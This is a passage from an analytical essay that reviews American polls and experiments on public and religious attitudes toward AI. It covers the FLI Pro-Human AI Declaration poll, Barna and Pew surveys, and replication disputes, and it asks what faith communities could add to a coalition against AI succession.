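### The Declaration's poll

In an online poll released by the Future of Life Institute alongside the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026, 1,004 likely American voters chose between two descriptions of how AI should develop (*New Poll*, 2026). In one, AI serves people and does not replace them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents concentrations of power, protects children and privacy, and holds companies accountable for harm. In the other, AI progresses fast, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works.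 Overall, 80% chose the first description and 10% chose the second. The first had the support of 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Donald Trump voters.

In a separate question on control, 77% said AI must stay under human control and 11% preferred to give it more independence. Asked about superintelligence, 69% wanted to prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely, and 9% disagreed.

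FLI commissioned the poll to support principles it was campaigning for, and the wording favours one answer. The first description contains at least six promises, and a voter might choose it for any of them. A mother who worries about her son's chatbot would probably choose it even if she had never heard of AI successionism. The second description mentions no benefits of AI, such as new medicines, which might have won it more support. The phrase about not replacing people comes closest to addressing succession, but many voters probably thought it was about their jobs.

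FLI also doesn't report the answers by religion, and the overall figure of 80% is compatible with a large difference between religious and non-religious voters. For example, if 70% of the voters were religious and 85% of the religious voters chose the first description, then about 68% of the non-religious voters must have chosen it, a gap of 17 points.

Other surveys confirm that many Americans are uneasy about AI, though the results depend a lot on the wording. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, asked 3,488 adults about AI's growing use in daily life. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In a Pew survey a year earlier, 61% wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives, according to the Church Times.

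Campaigners' use of such figures calls for caution. FLI released an earlier poll with its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, then said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo, presumably including people with no opinion.

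The result most relevant to succession comes from 2023, when 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). People who don't want conscious machines to exist are unlikely to want them to replace humanity. But some may have supported the ban on sentient AI to prevent the machines from suffering.

### Believers and the general public

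The most useful recent comparison is *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, by the Christian research company Barna. Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December.

| Statement | Practising Christians | All US adults | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat | 57% | 57% | 72% |
| AI is making the world a better place | 62% | 53% | 55% |
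| AI is improving my life | 66% | 53% | 59% |

In Barna's survey, practising Christians were no more likely than anyone else to call AI a threat, and they were more likely to be pleased with it. One would expect the opposite if belief in the image of God made people wary of AI in general. Barna also combined the answers into scores for opportunity and risk, and 19% of practising Christians rated AI high on both, compared with 7% of people with no faith.

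Barna didn't match the groups by age or politics. Its figures for "all US adults" also include practising Christians, so the real differences between them and other people are larger than the table shows. Barna produced the research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches and would like them to be comfortable with it. The most important limitation is that people can be enthusiastic about AI and still oppose letting it replace humanity.

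Earlier surveys had found more suspicion among believers. In 2023 Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's existence, and Business Insider reported that evangelicals and Trump voters were the most concerned. Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* reports that practising Christians trusted AI less than the public did, based on an American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults in January 2024.

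Christians may have come to like AI more after using it, or the surveys may differ only because their questions differed. If Christians did change their minds in under two years, their earlier suspicion probably had little to do with doctrine, since the doctrine hadn't changed.

One survey offers limited evidence that belief makes a difference. Lifeway Research (2026), a Southern Baptist polling organisation, surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers in September 2025 and found that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. According to Christianity Daily, the figure was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. But a churchgoer who merely dislikes the idea of a chatbot writing sermons would also say yes to this question. The question also can't show whether believers are more worried about AI than atheists, since atheists have little reason to worry about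 Christianity.

Politics also complicates the comparison. In the 2023 poll, 70% of Trump voters saw a danger to civilisation, compared with 60% of Biden voters. By June 2025 the Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned about AI, at 50% and 51%. Yet in FLI's poll the following February, Trump voters were 16 points less likely than Harris voters to choose the description with strict rules. Many conservatives may worry about AI as much as anyone and still dislike regulation. If evangelicals who vote Republican feel the same way, they would be allies against succession but might not support an international ban.

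All of these surveys are American, and the ones that focus on believers cover Christians. They provide almost no evidence about the views of Jews or Muslims, whose support the alliance argument also assumes.

### Moral advice from a machine

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that more religious Americans asked chatbots for moral advice more often. Its two studies, run in 2025 with 348 and 347 people, scored each person by how often they prayed and attended services. The correlations between this score and asking chatbots for moral advice were 0.31 and 0.33, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

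The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics, so it is one of the few results that compare religious people with otherwise similar people.

The main explanation seems to be that people who practise a religion ask for moral advice more often, including from sources unrelated to religion or AI. Zheng and colleagues also found that people who saw chatbots as moral authorities consulted them more. In the first study, religious people were more likely to see chatbots this way. In the second, this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other factors.

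Asking for advice is different from handing over a decision. A man who asks his priest, his sister and a chatbot whether to leave his job still has to make the decision himself. But Dorobantu expects people to give power to AI gradually, because it is convenient, and nothing in these studies suggests that religious practice would stop them.

### Thinking about God

A well-known set of experiments seemed to show that faith makes people trust AI more. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. Participants prompted to think about God became more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on subjects including food, mutual funds and dental procedures.

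The researchers explained this by saying that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. They also found support in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries, some of whom used automated financial advisers. If the explanation were right, it would be awkward for the alliance, because devotion to God would weaken people's confidence in human judgement.

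The finding has not held up well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, but not the other three, and found no effect distinguishable from zero. They could not explain why the effect had disappeared. FORRT's replication atlas lists the attempt as a failure, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.03.

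In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) argued that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, later work from Japan, compared religious groups in studies of 168 and 120 people. Writing about God made participants feel smaller, but that is only the first step in the explanation. The effect is too fragile to be strong evidence either way.

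### Thinking about robots

Other experiments are more encouraging for a coalition, although they aren't about religion. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) suggested, and tested in six studies with 3,312 people, that robots make the differences between humans look small. Christians and Muslims, for example, disagree about God but are both made of flesh and blood.

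In one study, participants divided bonuses among the workers of an imaginary community. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap fell to $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero.

Another study bears closely on the problem of building a coalition. Participants wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, an anxious experience or their breakfast. They then sorted a dozen groups, including Jews, Catholics, Muslims and political extremists of the left and right, into those that belonged with them and those that didn't. People who had written about robots put about one more group on their own side than the other participants did, but writing about robots had no overall effect on prejudice in this study.

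Across all six studies, Jackson and colleagues estimated that reminders of robots reduced prejudice by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. But in their data on 37 countries, prejudice had increased more in the countries that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose. So losing jobs to robots may increase prejudice, even if thinking about robots in an experiment reduces it.

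AI could also weaken the religious side of the alliance. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson et al., 2023), 1,400 people read about recent advances either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI reduced religious conviction more than reading about other sciences did, at least for a short time. If that also happens outside experiments, advances in AI might make people feel closer to the rest of humanity but also make them less religious.

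### What a better survey would ask

To test this directly, researchers could describe succession in plain words and ask people about the benevolent AI ruler and the peaceful extinction. They could tell half the participants that scientists had proved the AIs safe and conscious, then compare churchgoers with non-religious people of the same age, education and politics.

If the proof persuaded many non-religious people but few churchgoers, religion would be giving churchgoers a motive other than caution. FLI's question about superintelligence can't show this, because Stuart Russell and Johnnie Moore would both answer yes, though they signed the call for a prohibition for different reasons.

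Asking people for their reasons would also help. A churchgoer might reject succession because she loves her grandchildren, without ever thinking of Genesis.

### Motives, trust and reach

On current evidence, opposition to uncontrolled AI is widespread in the United States, but nothing shows that it is distinctively religious. A better survey could still find a difference between religious and nonreligious people. If it did, faith communities would bring the coalition people it badly needs, those who would still refuse to be replaced after engineers had made AI safe.

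If there is no difference, churches would mainly add organisation, trust and reach. These are worth having even when most people already agree, because answering a survey takes little effort. A senator can ignore a survey answer chosen by 80% of voters more easily than forty parishioners who travel to her office together.

Religious leaders may also be good at finding words that other people accept. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has endorsed the Declaration. Voters read five unattributed statements about AI. Pope Leo's, which called on the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment, won the most agreement, at 60%. Sam Altman's, about faster scientific progress, got 38%, and Marc Andreessen's, which called developing AI a moral obligation, got 32%. But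 Leo's statement was also the hardest to disagree with, since few people oppose moral discernment in engineers, and it didn't mention replacement.

Churches have limited reach on this issue. Lifeway Research found that only 42% of churchgoers would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI, and 43% would not. Barna found that pastors were 15 percentage points more likely than practising Christians to call AI a threat, so a pastor who joins a campaign may find his congregation less worried than he is. Parents may respond better to other subjects, such as jobs. When Toscano and Stone asked voters with children at home what worried them about their children's future, 38% chose AI's effect on jobs and 26% chose passing on their religion.

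Trust also depends on who is speaking. PRRI (2026) found that 56% of Americans had a favourable view of Pope Leo and 34% had a favourable view of Trump. Republicans, however, viewed Trump more favourably than Leo, by 79% to 47%, as did white evangelicals. Trump has signed an order seeking "minimally burdensome" national rules for AI companies. A Baptist pastor in Tennessee who wanted stricter rules might therefore do better to quote the AI principles that Southern Baptists published in 2019 than the pope.
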